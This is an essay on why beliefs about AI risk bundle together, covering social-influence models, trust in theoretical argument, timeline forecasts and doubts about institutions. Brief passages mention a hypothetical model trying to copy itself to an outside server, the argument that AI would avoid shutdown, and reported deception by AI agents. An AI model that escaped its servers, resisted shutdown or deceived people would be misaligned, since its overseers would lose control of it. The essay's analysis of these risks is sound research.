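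Finding enough participants would be difficult. A comparison of two groups needs about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce this to about 145 per group, if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. LEAP's 339 experts would then be enough for two groups but not for four. Members of the public are easier to recruit, but most have thought little about AI risk, and the model predicts weak effects for such people.

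Repeated surveys would be easier to run, and could show whether mixed positions are unstable. In the model, if a person with three pessimistic beliefs and one optimistic belief reconsiders the optimistic one, she has a 95% chance of becoming pessimistic about it when attention is 0.5, and a 65% chance when it is 0.1. Researchers would need at least three rounds of questions to test this. If the same belief differs from a person's others in both of the first two rounds, it probably isn't an answering mistake, so researchers could check whether that belief is more likely than her others to have changed by the third.

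They could also look at timing. If beliefs influence each other, a change in one should tend to come before changes in linked beliefs, whereas a change in a general feeling should affect them all at about the same time. News complicates this, because a single event can affect several beliefs. An alarming demonstration by one company might change someone's opinion of AI systems' goals that day and, for a separate reason, her opinion of regulators a month later, when they fail to act.

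Researchers could question some panel members only at the beginning and end of the study to check whether repeated questioning itself makes opinions more correlated.

Researchers could look for hysteresis after a retraction. Suppose a laboratory reports that its model tried to copy itself to an outside server, and two months later finds that a faulty test caused the result. People whose opinions change smoothly should return to about where they started. If consistency pressure is strong, some of those who became alarmed should stay alarmed, and they should mostly be people who follow the subject closely. Some might have found other reasons to worry in the meantime, so the researchers would have to ask what else they had read.

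## Do the bundles come from social influence or from each person's reasoning?

The pressure to be consistent acts within one person's mind, but people also pick up opinions from those around them. This copying can make beliefs cluster even when nobody has tried to connect them.

### How contact bundles unrelated opinions

*Why do liberals drink lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) found 14,436 statistically significant correlations between Americans' politics and their lifestyles in the General Social Survey. Conservatives were more likely to enjoy country music and approve of spanking children, while liberals were more likely to enjoy reggae and read horoscopes. Differences in age, schooling, class and other background traits left much of this unexplained.

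DellaPosta and colleagues explain opinion bundles with two processes. Similar people tend to associate with each other (*homophily*), and people who associate influence each other. These processes reinforce each other, because people with more in common talk more and so become more alike. In their computer simulation, people selectively adopted their neighbours' opinions, and opinions with no intrinsic connection became correlated.

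An older model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, described in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018), helps show why. When two people meet, the chance that one copies an answer from the other equals the share of answers they already have in common, so people with no answers in common never influence each other.

Suppose everyone answers yes or no to the four questions in the AI bundle, and anyone can meet anyone. People who share some but not all answers keep changing each other's minds, so opinions stop changing only when any two people share either all four answers or none. There is only one way to disagree with somebody on all four questions, so at most two groups can remain. If two do, every belief correlates perfectly with every other, positively or negatively.

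But contact alone wouldn't usually produce the bundle that people describe in the AI debate. The 16 possible sets of answers form eight pairs of opposites. Only one pair has complete pessimists on one side and complete optimists on the other, so it would come up one time in eight if the pair were chosen at random. In the other seven, both groups mix gloomy and hopeful answers. For example, people who expect a fast takeoff and competent governments might disagree with people who expect a slow takeoff and incompetent governments.

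A small initial bias could be enough to determine which opinions cluster. When DellaPosta and colleagues let people's backgrounds affect their opinions very slightly in a model, homophily and social influence greatly amplified the effect. Similarly, a modest argument connecting takeoff speed to alignment difficulty, or a slight tendency toward pessimism, could produce a correlation that is barely noticeable among people thinking alone but becomes strong after years of conversation.

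DellaPosta and colleagues mention, as a joke, the theory that liberals drink lattes because they prefer foreign things. Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (2018) reports that this is roughly right, because attitudes to globalization explained the link between lattes and politics, while income, gender and the local supply of lattes did not. Those attitudes may themselves have spread socially. Still, a pairing that looks arbitrary, like this one, can have a reason behind it, and the same may be true of two beliefs about AI.

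### Ten parallel worlds

Real people's opinions can also line up by accident. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments with 4,581 Americans, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Participants answered questions about 20 issues on which the parties had no strong positions yet, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies.

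In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided the participants among ten "worlds". In eight of these, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and their answers then updated what the next person saw. In the other two, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

In the first experiment, the parties differed by about 10 percentage points on the average issue when people answered independently. With social influence, they differed by 29 points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 points among the rest. Which party took which side was close to random. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in some worlds and less supportive in others. In a typical comparison of two influence worlds, the parties had swapped sides on an issue 49% of the time.

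The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The difference between the parties among these ten correlated at 0.67 with the difference among everyone who answered later. The differences in the independent worlds correlated less strongly with that later difference (Macy and colleagues report 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another).

The experiment also produced bundles. Of the 190 possible pairs of issues, 129 had a statistically significant correlation in at least one influence world, but the correlations in one world explained on average only 3% of the variation in those of another. In one world, for example, people who agreed with the statement on banning cryptocurrencies were less likely to agree that life will be better in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), while in another they were more likely to (0.20).

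Influence was weaker in the second experiment, which offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Before predicting, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position. Early movers' responses were a weaker predictor of the later division (0.42) than responses in the independent worlds were (0.69). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted participants' attention from the trend to the content of the issue.

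This is some reason to expect less copying among people who study AI risk, since they spend far longer on the arguments than someone clicking through a survey. Macy and colleagues also strengthened the effect on purpose by showing statements in party colours and asking each person to answer "as a" Democrat or Republican. On the other hand, the participants never spoke to each other and had no friends, jobs or reputations at stake.

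AI risk was also once an unfamiliar issue that only a handful of people wrote about. If those early writers had feared the technology but trusted governments to manage it, perhaps most worried people would now do the same. This is conjecture, since nobody can rerun the history of the debate to test it.

### Trusting people who agree with you

The participants in that experiment followed their party without seeing any evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor found that unrelated beliefs also line up among people who test ideas, share honest results and care only about the truth, if they trust evidence less when it comes from someone they disagree with.

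In their model, each person faces two unrelated questions. For example, one could be whether a new training method makes models honest more often than the old one, and the other whether a new type of inspection catches more faults than the old one. The old method works half the time. In this example, the new one works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. People use whichever method they think is better and tell everyone the results. Those who prefer the old method learn nothing from their own tests, because everyone already knows how well it works.

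Ana gives the new training method a 40% chance of being better. She puts the chance that a test of it succeeds at 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If she were certain that a test had succeeded, her 40% would rise to 0.24/0.48, or 50%. If she were certain it had failed, her 40% would fall to 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

Now a colleague reports a success. Ana's confidence that it really happened is

trust = 1 − d × m × (1 − 0.48)

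with a minimum of zero. Here m is her general level of mistrust, which we can set at 2, and d is how far apart she and her colleague are on *both* questions. If they differ by a on one and b on the other, d is √(a² + b²). She then takes a weighted average:

new estimate = trust × 50% + (1 − trust) × 31%

The table shows what happens when three colleagues report the same success. All three give the training method a 70% chance of being better, which is 0.3 away from Ana's estimate, but how far they are from her on inspections varies.

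| Colleague | Difference on inspections | Distance d | Ana's trust | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 0 | 0.30 | 69% | 44% |
| Cleo | 0.4 | 0.50 | 48% | 40% |
| Dev | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% | 33% |

Ivo persuades Ana a little, and Cleo has no effect. Dev's good news makes her more doubtful, although his opinion of inspections has nothing to do with whether his test succeeded. Over many rounds, Ana will follow the people who agree with her about inspections, and her view of training methods will come to match theirs.

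If m is at most 0.71, everyone influences everyone else at least slightly and the group ends in agreement. As mistrust grows, the group becomes more likely to split on both questions, and people's beliefs on the two questions correlate more than they would if people judged each question separately. The correlation is strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. When mistrust is very high, four factions can form, one for each combination of answers, and the correlation weakens. Factions also form if Ana simply ignores Dev. They form with three questions too, though the extra correlation is usually smaller.

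Mistrust also makes the group less accurate. The people who wrongly reject the new method aren't testing it, so they depend on reports from the people they trust least.

Ana's rule makes some sense, because nobody can check every expert's work and someone who seems to have been wrong before is less likely to be right. Most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did something similar when they said it wouldn't affect them if alignment researchers changed their minds. But we don't know how closely AI researchers follow this rule. Weatherall and O'Connor note that people could instead judge a source by the belief they share most closely, in which case discussing more subjects would give opponents more reasons to listen to each other.

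Like Axelrod's model, Weatherall and O'Connor's doesn't explain the direction of a correlation. They count factions as present whether the beliefs correlate positively or negatively, so mistrust can explain why opinions on alignment predict opinions on institutions, but not why pessimism about one goes with pessimism about the other.

### When the beliefs have to fit together

People may also copy each other's sense of which beliefs belong together. Goldberg and Stein introduced this theory, called *associative diffusion*, in 2018. Suppose a newcomer hears a speaker predict a fast takeoff and mock regulators in the same talk. She can learn that these opinions go together without adopting either. If she later becomes convinced of a fast takeoff, she will feel some pressure to distrust regulators too. This resembles Converse's "what goes with what", but in Goldberg and Stein's model, bundles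 can form without a party or an elite to invent them.

Goldberg and Stein found that distinct bundles can form even when everybody observes everybody else, and that dividing people into clusters makes the differences smaller. In most models of influence, by contrast, opinions differ only if people are partly cut off from each other, because free mixing leads to agreement.

In *The Complexity of Associative Diffusion*, DellaPosta and Davoodi (2021) replicated Goldberg and Stein's model and found that clustering consistently reduced variation only in small groups. In larger populations where people needed repeated reminders of which things go together, clusters could produce as much variation as free mixing, and sometimes more. Goldberg and Stein replied that the replication made an error in how people update their preferences, and that correcting it makes free mixing produce more variation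 at any population size. Both sides find that bundles can form without clusters, so getting concerned people and sceptics to read each other's work wouldn't necessarily break up the bundles.

Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn (2016), in *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity*, modeled both the pressure to hold coherent beliefs and the pressure to conform to others. Each person in their model has a positive or negative association between each pair of five concepts. Three concepts fit together if the product of their three associations is positive. Suppose someone associates regulation positively with safety and AI companies negatively with safety. If she then hears that AI companies support regulation, a positive association, the product is negative, and she has a reason to doubt one of the three associations.

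At each step, one person suggests an association to another. The receiver's "energy" is

H = J × (incoherence of her associations) + I × (disagreement with her contacts)

where J and I set how much she cares about coherence and conformity. She accepts the suggestion if it lowers H. If it would raise H by ΔH, she accepts it with probability e^(−ΔH/T), where T is her openness to persuasion.

Five concepts have ten associations and form ten groups of three. Each association belongs to three of these groups, so reversing one in a fully coherent set makes those three groups inconsistent and raises the incoherence score from −1 to −0.4. She would accept this reversal 55% of the time if J and T were both 2 and we ignored her contacts. If J were 4 and T still 2, she would accept it only 30% of the time.

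When coherence and conformity had similar strength, two large belief systems could coexist in a population of 10,000, even after hundreds of billions of steps. Rodriguez and colleagues also added *zealots*, who try to convert others but never change their minds. Converting the whole population took about half as many zealots when their beliefs were coherent as when they were incoherent. Converts to incoherent beliefs tended to drift away. Small communities could resist the majority by limiting contact with outsiders. If their members cared enough about coherence, they could keep their beliefs even while mixing completely with everyone else.

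If coherent sets of beliefs spread better and keep more converts, that could explain why contact would favour the all-gloomy and all-hopeful bundles over the other seven pairs. Someone who expects AI to be uncontrollable and governments to handle it well may be easier to argue out of one of those beliefs. All of these results come from simulations, and the model can't show that a successful bundle is true. Rodriguez and colleagues stress that coherence in their sense isn't the same as logical consistency, and that a complicated truth may spread less well than a neat falsehood.

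### What is known about AI safety communities

The table separates findings that studies have documented from ideas about how influence might work in the AI debate.

| Route | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the field | In Field's survey, safety researchers were much less likely than academics to call the risks overstated | Worried people choose the work, or the work makes people worried |
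| Hiring and funding | Open Philanthropy's staff recommended some of the concerned forecasters in a study that it also funded | Employers and funders favour applicants who hold the whole bundle |
| Shared reading | Some listeners raised their estimates after an hour-long talk by Soares | Reading lists teach several pessimistic beliefs together |
| Deference | Concerned forecasters would worry less if leading alignment researchers did | Newcomers copy a prominent person's views on subjects they haven't studied |
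| Labels | Party labels more than doubled partisan differences in the experiment by Macy and colleagues | "Doomer" and "accelerationist" work like party labels |

Hiring people for being worried about AI in general would make their specific beliefs less positively correlated, even though the staff would look uniformly pessimistic compared with outsiders. Suppose half of people are pessimistic about takeoff speed, half are pessimistic about institutions, and the two views are unrelated. If a safety organisation hires anyone who is pessimistic about at least one of them, a third of its staff will be pessimistic about both, a third only about takeoff speed and a third only about institutions. Among the staff, the two beliefs then have a correlation of −0.5. If the beliefs correlate positively among safety researchers, something other than this kind of hiring must be responsible, such as influence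 or good arguments.

Reading is hard to classify as social influence or reasoning, because an essay can change someone's mind through its arguments, its author's reputation or both. If a reader can restate the argument for a fast takeoff and say what would change her mind, she probably reasoned her way to that view. If she remembers only that a respected researcher holds it, she has deferred. Deference can be sensible, because few people have time to study both neural networks and the history of regulation. But a reader who defers would take on the researcher's whole bundle, including any beliefs the researcher had hardly thought about.

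However, prominent people disagree. Christiano and Kokotajlo put different weight on the arguments linking timelines to takeoff speed, and Ngo described five clusters of alignment researchers. If deference were the main cause, we should see a separate bundle around each leading figure. Bensinger's survey is also evidence against strong conformity, since safety researchers at leading organisations agreed less than he had predicted.

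The conjecture about labels would be easy to test. An "accelerationist" wants AI developed as fast as possible, and a "doomer" thinks it will probably end in catastrophe. Researchers could choose obscure technical questions about AI and tell a random half of participants which answer most doomers give. If self-described doomers moved towards that answer and accelerationists moved away from it, the labels would have some of the influence on opinion that party has in American politics. Weatherall and O'Connor found in simulations that a fixed identity can have this effect even if it has no connection with the question. The side that each group took varied from one run to the next.

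### "They were already convinced"

A safety researcher could reply that she formed her views before she joined the group. She studied the arguments, concluded that AI was dangerous and then looked for people working on the problem. Her colleagues agree with her because they did the same. Most cancer researchers think cancer is a serious disease, and people don't usually attribute that agreement to social influence.

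It's very hard to refute this by watching who agrees with whom. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump because his friend Joey's example inspired him. Or they might have met on a roller coaster because both love thrills, and that love of thrills would have led each of them to jump anyway.

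Following people over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two researchers find abstract arguments unusually persuasive, and this leads both to the same fellowship. In March, one decides that governments will fail to control AI, and in June the other does too. The shared trait could have produced both changes, even if the opinion seems to have spread from one to the other. Controlling for their earlier opinions doesn't rule this out, because those opinions only partly reveal the trait. Shalizi and Thomas show that to tell the two explanations apart, one has to measure everything about the trait that affects either people's opinions or their choice of friends, or make strong assumptions about how influence works.

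Social influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a personal trait. In one of their simulations, people with similar traits became friends and then copied each other's choices. The trait then predicted the choices well, although it had no direct effect on them. So if people who like abstract arguments worry more about AI, it could be because they spend time together and that opinion happened to spread among them.

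The reply is weaker if people join after accepting only part of the bundle. Someone may become convinced that alignment is hard, take a job in AI safety and start distrusting governments a year later. Her own reasoning explains why she thinks alignment is hard and why she joined, but her distrust of governments may come from her colleagues. Researchers therefore need to know which beliefs she held before she joined, not just whether she was "already convinced".

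### What would tell the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it works alone.

| Observation | Influence from the group | Selection into the group | Each person's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities with the same evidence but little contact | Different bundles | The same bundle, if the same sort of people join | Much the same bundle |
| When newcomers adopt the beliefs | Soon after joining | Before joining | As they study each question, whether or not they join |
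| Applicants who narrowly got in or missed out | Those who got in come to hold more of the bundle | No lasting difference | Little difference, if both keep studying |
| Fellows randomly assigned to mentors | They adopt even the mentor's unsupported views | No effect | They adopt only views the mentor can support |
| People who leave the field | The bundle loosens | No change | No change without new arguments |

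Isolated communities may be hard to find. Researchers in China and the United States work under different governments, but many read the same papers in English. They might also disagree about institutional competence because their institutions differ. Comparing their beliefs about goal-directedness and takeoff speed would avoid that problem.

The order in which newcomers adopt the beliefs is easier to study. A fellowship could survey applicants before deciding whom to accept, promise not to look at the answers until later, and ask the same questions after six months and two years. If people arrive worried about alignment and only later come to distrust institutions, researchers could ask them why. Those who learned that distrust from colleagues should find it harder to give a reason, or all give the same one.

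Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out would address much of Shalizi and Thomas's objection, because the two groups should be similar even in traits that nobody has measured. Researchers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and several years of a large programme could supply that many. However, rejected applicants may find other jobs in AI safety, which would make the effect of joining look smaller than it is.

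Random assignment to mentors would be an even cleaner test, provided that the mentors disagree. They could come from Ngo's two most pessimistic clusters, which disagree about where the danger comes from. All fellows could read the same essays from both clusters, so that they differed mainly in whom they worked with. If fellows came to share their mentors' views on questions that the mentors had never discussed with them, argument would be an unlikely explanation.

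## Does trust in theoretical argument explain the split?

A taste for abstract argument could draw people into the same fellowship, but it could also shape their views on AI directly. Much of the case for worrying about AI is reasoning about systems that nobody has built. People who trust such reasoning, even over many steps, might accept the whole set of pessimistic views, while people who prefer trends and base rates (how often similar things have happened before) might reject it. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned forecasters trusted theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

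### How one habit could shape four beliefs

For each belief, theory tends to support the pessimistic answer and the historical record tends to support the optimistic one.

| Belief | Theory | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | AI that can do AI research will speed up its own improvement | Electricity took decades to change the economy |
| Goal-directedness | Almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown | Chess programs became superhuman without resisting shutdown |
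| Alignment difficulty | Nobody can safely test a method on a system strong enough to defeat it | Engineers usually find faults and fix them |
| Institutional competence | Competitors take risks that all of them would rather avoid | Regulators helped to make flying safe |

The record is least clear on how well institutions manage risk. People who think of aircraft may be more confident that regulators will cope than people who think of climate change.

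Suppose that for each of the four beliefs, theory implies a 90% chance of the pessimistic answer, the record implies 10%, and people take a weighted average of the two. Someone who gives theory 80% of the weight ends up at 74% on all four beliefs, and someone who gives it 20% ends up at 26%. If people differ only in this weight, the beliefs correlate perfectly, even if nobody has a general feeling of doom or copies anyone else. Multiplying the four chances together gives the first person a P(doom) of 30% and the second 0.5%.

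Trust in theory, unlike a general feeling of doom, should also make people expect extraordinary benefits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe that many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to overcome the practical obstacles to change. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, and want to slow AI down for that reason. So trust in theory could explain why people expect AI to become enormously powerful, but something else must explain why only some of them expect it to go badly.

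### Engineers, philosophers and a forecaster

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two styles of thinking about AI safety in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). People who take the "engineering" approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the "philosophy" approach start from very advanced systems and take thought experiments seriously, even ones that are implausible for any current system.

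Practical evidence and theoretical argument can lead to the same worry. An engineer may worry about misaligned objectives because of Facebook's recommendation system, and a philosopher because of the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But the philosopher is more confident that the problem is big and thinks it could threaten humanity's existence. They also draw different lessons from self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions. The philosopher may expect more data to fix this, but worries more about situations where people couldn't supply the right data even in principle.

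Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side and ended up between the engineers and the philosophers. Machine learning systems have repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, so he thinks an engineer who takes that record seriously should expect more surprises and give weight to thought experiments. But he also thinks the philosophers underrate how much experiments on current systems can reveal about future ones. In a reply to a reader of the next essay in the series, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guessed that most of the field relies 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy, and recommended a split closer to half and half. If trust in theory varies by degrees like this, the beliefs that depend on it should form a continuum rather than two camps.

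Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, wanted to explain why the machine learning field seemed to him remarkably relaxed, even though 48% of its researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly. He suggested four differences in mindset: many researchers make cautious-sounding predictions when they should be making cautious decisions, wait for an unmistakable alarm, assume that AGI will resemble familiar systems, and think about extinction in the detached way that people think about myths.

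He illustrates the first of these with a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design assumes ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy trucks. This distinction explains how two people with the same P(doom) could want very different policies, but not why people's estimates differ. Of Bensinger's four points, the assumption that AGI will resemble familiar systems has the most to do with how people form their beliefs.

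A commenter replied that the main difference is how far people trust abstract arguments when there is little direct evidence. On this view, many researchers have no stable estimate of the chance of extinction, and the number they give on a survey means very little. Part of the dispute would then be between people who have a forecast and people who doubt that anyone can make one.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere places himself nearer the doubtful end because he distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. His example from economics is a tax on the value of land, which seems unable to distort anyone's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. But somebody has to measure what the land is worth without its buildings, and the measurement can reintroduce distortions. Arguments about AGI have many steps where this could happen, and small doubts about each step multiply.

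Sempere also suspects that the available arguments are a biased selection. A small community has spent years developing reasons to worry about AGI, while people who find the idea absurd work on other things. The published arguments could then favour worry even if everyone judged them fairly. One reply was that people have by now put a lot of effort into both sides, so it is better to examine the arguments themselves than to wonder what might be missing.

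Despite his doubts, Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10%, around 80 times the median of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, though he may have meant something different by "doom". Distrust of long arguments is a good reason not to be 96% sure of catastrophe, as someone he had met at a social event was, but a much weaker reason for a P(doom) of 0.1%.

### Base rates need a theory too

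Concerned people reply that using a base rate requires deciding which cases are comparable, and that this decision requires a theory. Bensinger points out that the harmlessness of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is evidence about AGI only if the two are similar in the ways that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, and objects to visions that treat it like a separate species. Comparing AI with a separate species would give a much gloomier base rate, since species have often done badly after a more capable competitor arrived.

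Suppose a person thinks the risk of extinction is 0.1% if AI is like earlier technologies, such as electricity, and 50% if it is like a more capable species. If she gives the second comparison a 10% chance of being right, her P(doom) is 5.1%. If she gives it a 1% chance, her P(doom) is still 0.6%. To reach the sceptics' median of 0.12%, she would have to give it about 1 chance in 2,500. So a very low P(doom) also depends on great confidence in a theory, in this case that AI is like earlier technologies.

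A sceptic can still reasonably trust a short argument more than a long one, and choosing a comparison takes one judgement, whereas a detailed account of how AI takes over the world takes many. But both sides rely on theory, so "theory against evidence" is a poor description of the dispute. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes the "AI as Normal Technology" view as a sort of causal model, and he bases it on a theory of how innovations spread.

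### Extrapolators who disagree

People who base their forecasts on measured trends can still disagree widely, which suggests that trust in theory isn't the main difference. When Epoch AI compared Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's timelines, Erdil's was decades longer, largely because the two disagreed about what a high benchmark score means.

Forecasts based on the time-horizon trend still depend on judgment. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. To predict from the trend when an AI could replace a company's software engineers, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon that would require. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years of work to one because a new model had impressed him. He estimated that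 time horizons were doubling every four months.

Suppose that AI can now do one-hour tasks reliably enough, and that a year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait if every doubling takes 4 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months | 29 months |
| 100 years | 17.6 | 70 months | 34 months |

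(In the last column, the first doubling takes four months.) Even a hundredfold disagreement about the horizon needed changes the date by only about two years. Someone who expects a wait of several decades has to think that the trend will slow a lot, or that no result on tests like these would be enough. The data can't rule out either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagree about whether the trend will accelerate.

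Both of the best-known scenarios for AI's future also appeal to evidence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) draws on extrapolated trends, war games and expert comments. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, draws on the history of earlier technologies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in July 2025 where people from both sides looked for short-term predictions they strongly disagreed about and, to their surprise, found none.

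Both sides thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan think these benchmarks are poor measures of the ability to do a real job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen agree that scores and usefulness differ, but they think the gap is smaller and that some benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

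Their long-term disagreement is mostly about what happens after that, and neither side's claim is a simple extrapolation. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo's team runs, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the results would make any calculation of what AI can't do irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI has to learn from use in the real world, which limits the pace however clever the design.

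By late 2026 the disagreement between extrapolators had narrowed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together for what he had expected to be a debate. They differed mainly over whether AI could speed up its own research enormously without more computing power, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, because he thought the evidence was too weak for more, and Kokotajlo gave it over 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that the world needed a plan in either case. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which seems earlier than his old position, though he may have been forecasting a different milestone.

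### What happened when the evidence came in

If sceptics were only waiting for evidence, they should have changed their views as it arrived, and there has been plenty of evidence on the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

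Superforecasters are known for relying on base rates, so this result counts against one way of using evidence. It doesn't clearly favor theory, because steep measured trends were also a reason to expect fast progress. In AI, trends and base rates have supported opposite forecasts, even though relying on them sounds like a single habit. Someone who extended the benchmark curves would have expected much more progress than someone who asked how quickly technologies usually change the world.

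The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions in response to measurements, which people who cared only about theory would have had no reason to do. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately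 slow down.

Some doubters also changed their minds. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed unable to produce insights at the frontier of knowledge. He withdrew the objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) because models were by then solving important open problems in mathematics and held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), which collects reactions to METR's estimate, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. De Neufville and Patel revised their views of what AI can do, which needn't change their views of how hard it is to align.

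Others point to different evidence. On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project published its new dates, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects on society. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly and say they take self-improvement seriously. But they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, looks at how people use AI and finds the pattern so ordinary that it's boring. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who objects that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

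It would be unfair to call all of this moving the goalposts. Narayanan and Kapoor were already arguing in April 2025 that adoption would be slower than invention, and they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers won over by a disappointing GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. By that reasoning, the performance of one model shouldn't count for or against their view. They do accept, in the joint essay, that self-improving AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 he still thought the framework was correct, barring a break such as self-improvement, but "fairly general" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether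 such an assistant exists.

The evidence on goals and alignment is much harder to interpret. The deception that METR found among AI agents in 2026 fits what concerned people had predicted, but METR knew of no drastic attempts to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. Current AI systems mostly seem pleasant, and Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much this tells us about systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people. No measurement of present systems can settle that without an assumption about how they will change, so trust in theory should still make the most difference here. If trust in theory matters as much as the hypothesis implies, disagreement about timelines should shrink faster than disagreement about alignment.

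A more direct test would measure people's trust in theoretical arguments, using cases from medicine or economics where the outcome is known but obscure. Arguments about AI wouldn't work, because people who already accept the conclusion will probably rate the reasoning highly. Researchers could use, for example, the case of some drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which looked likely to save lives after a heart attack until a large trial found that they increased deaths. Participants would estimate how likely each argument's conclusion was to be true, then answer questions about the four AI beliefs. If trust in theory causes these beliefs to cluster, people who trusted the arguments more should be more pessimistic about AI, and the four beliefs should hardly correlate among people with equal trust.

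## Why does doubt about institutions go with doubt about alignment?

Doubt about institutions seems to go with doubt about alignment. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the concerned forecasters had less confidence in society's response than the sceptics did. Trust in theory explains doubt about alignment better than doubt about institutions, because people can doubt governments on their historical record alone.

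Doubt about institutions and doubt about alignment may be the oddest pairing in the cluster. Whether a training method produces an honest AI system depends on algorithms and data, while whether a regulator enforces its rules depends on money, staff and elections.

There are at least three possible explanations. Harder alignment would demand more care, so people who expect alignment to be hard would find the same institutions less adequate. People might also believe that anything complex is hard to steer, whether a neural network or a government. Or a general mood, like the one Heninger suspected, might influence both answers.

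### Good enough for what?

A generally competent institution can still not be good enough for a particular job. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* recounts a conversation about which organisations are fit to develop AGI safely. One person listed organisations that seemed trustworthy in general, and agreed that the list should include Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. The essay's author didn't think Lightcone was nearly reliable enough. The other person replied that if even Lightcone wasn't, "we're just pretty doomed". The two may have disagreed only about what the job requires, not about how reliable Lightcone is.

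Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, has a simple model that makes this link explicit. Nobody knows how strong oversight has to be for a trained AI system to do what its overseers intended. In his model, P(doom) depends mainly on whether the people training powerful systems have oversight that strong. Better technical methods matter most, but sensible institutions also help.

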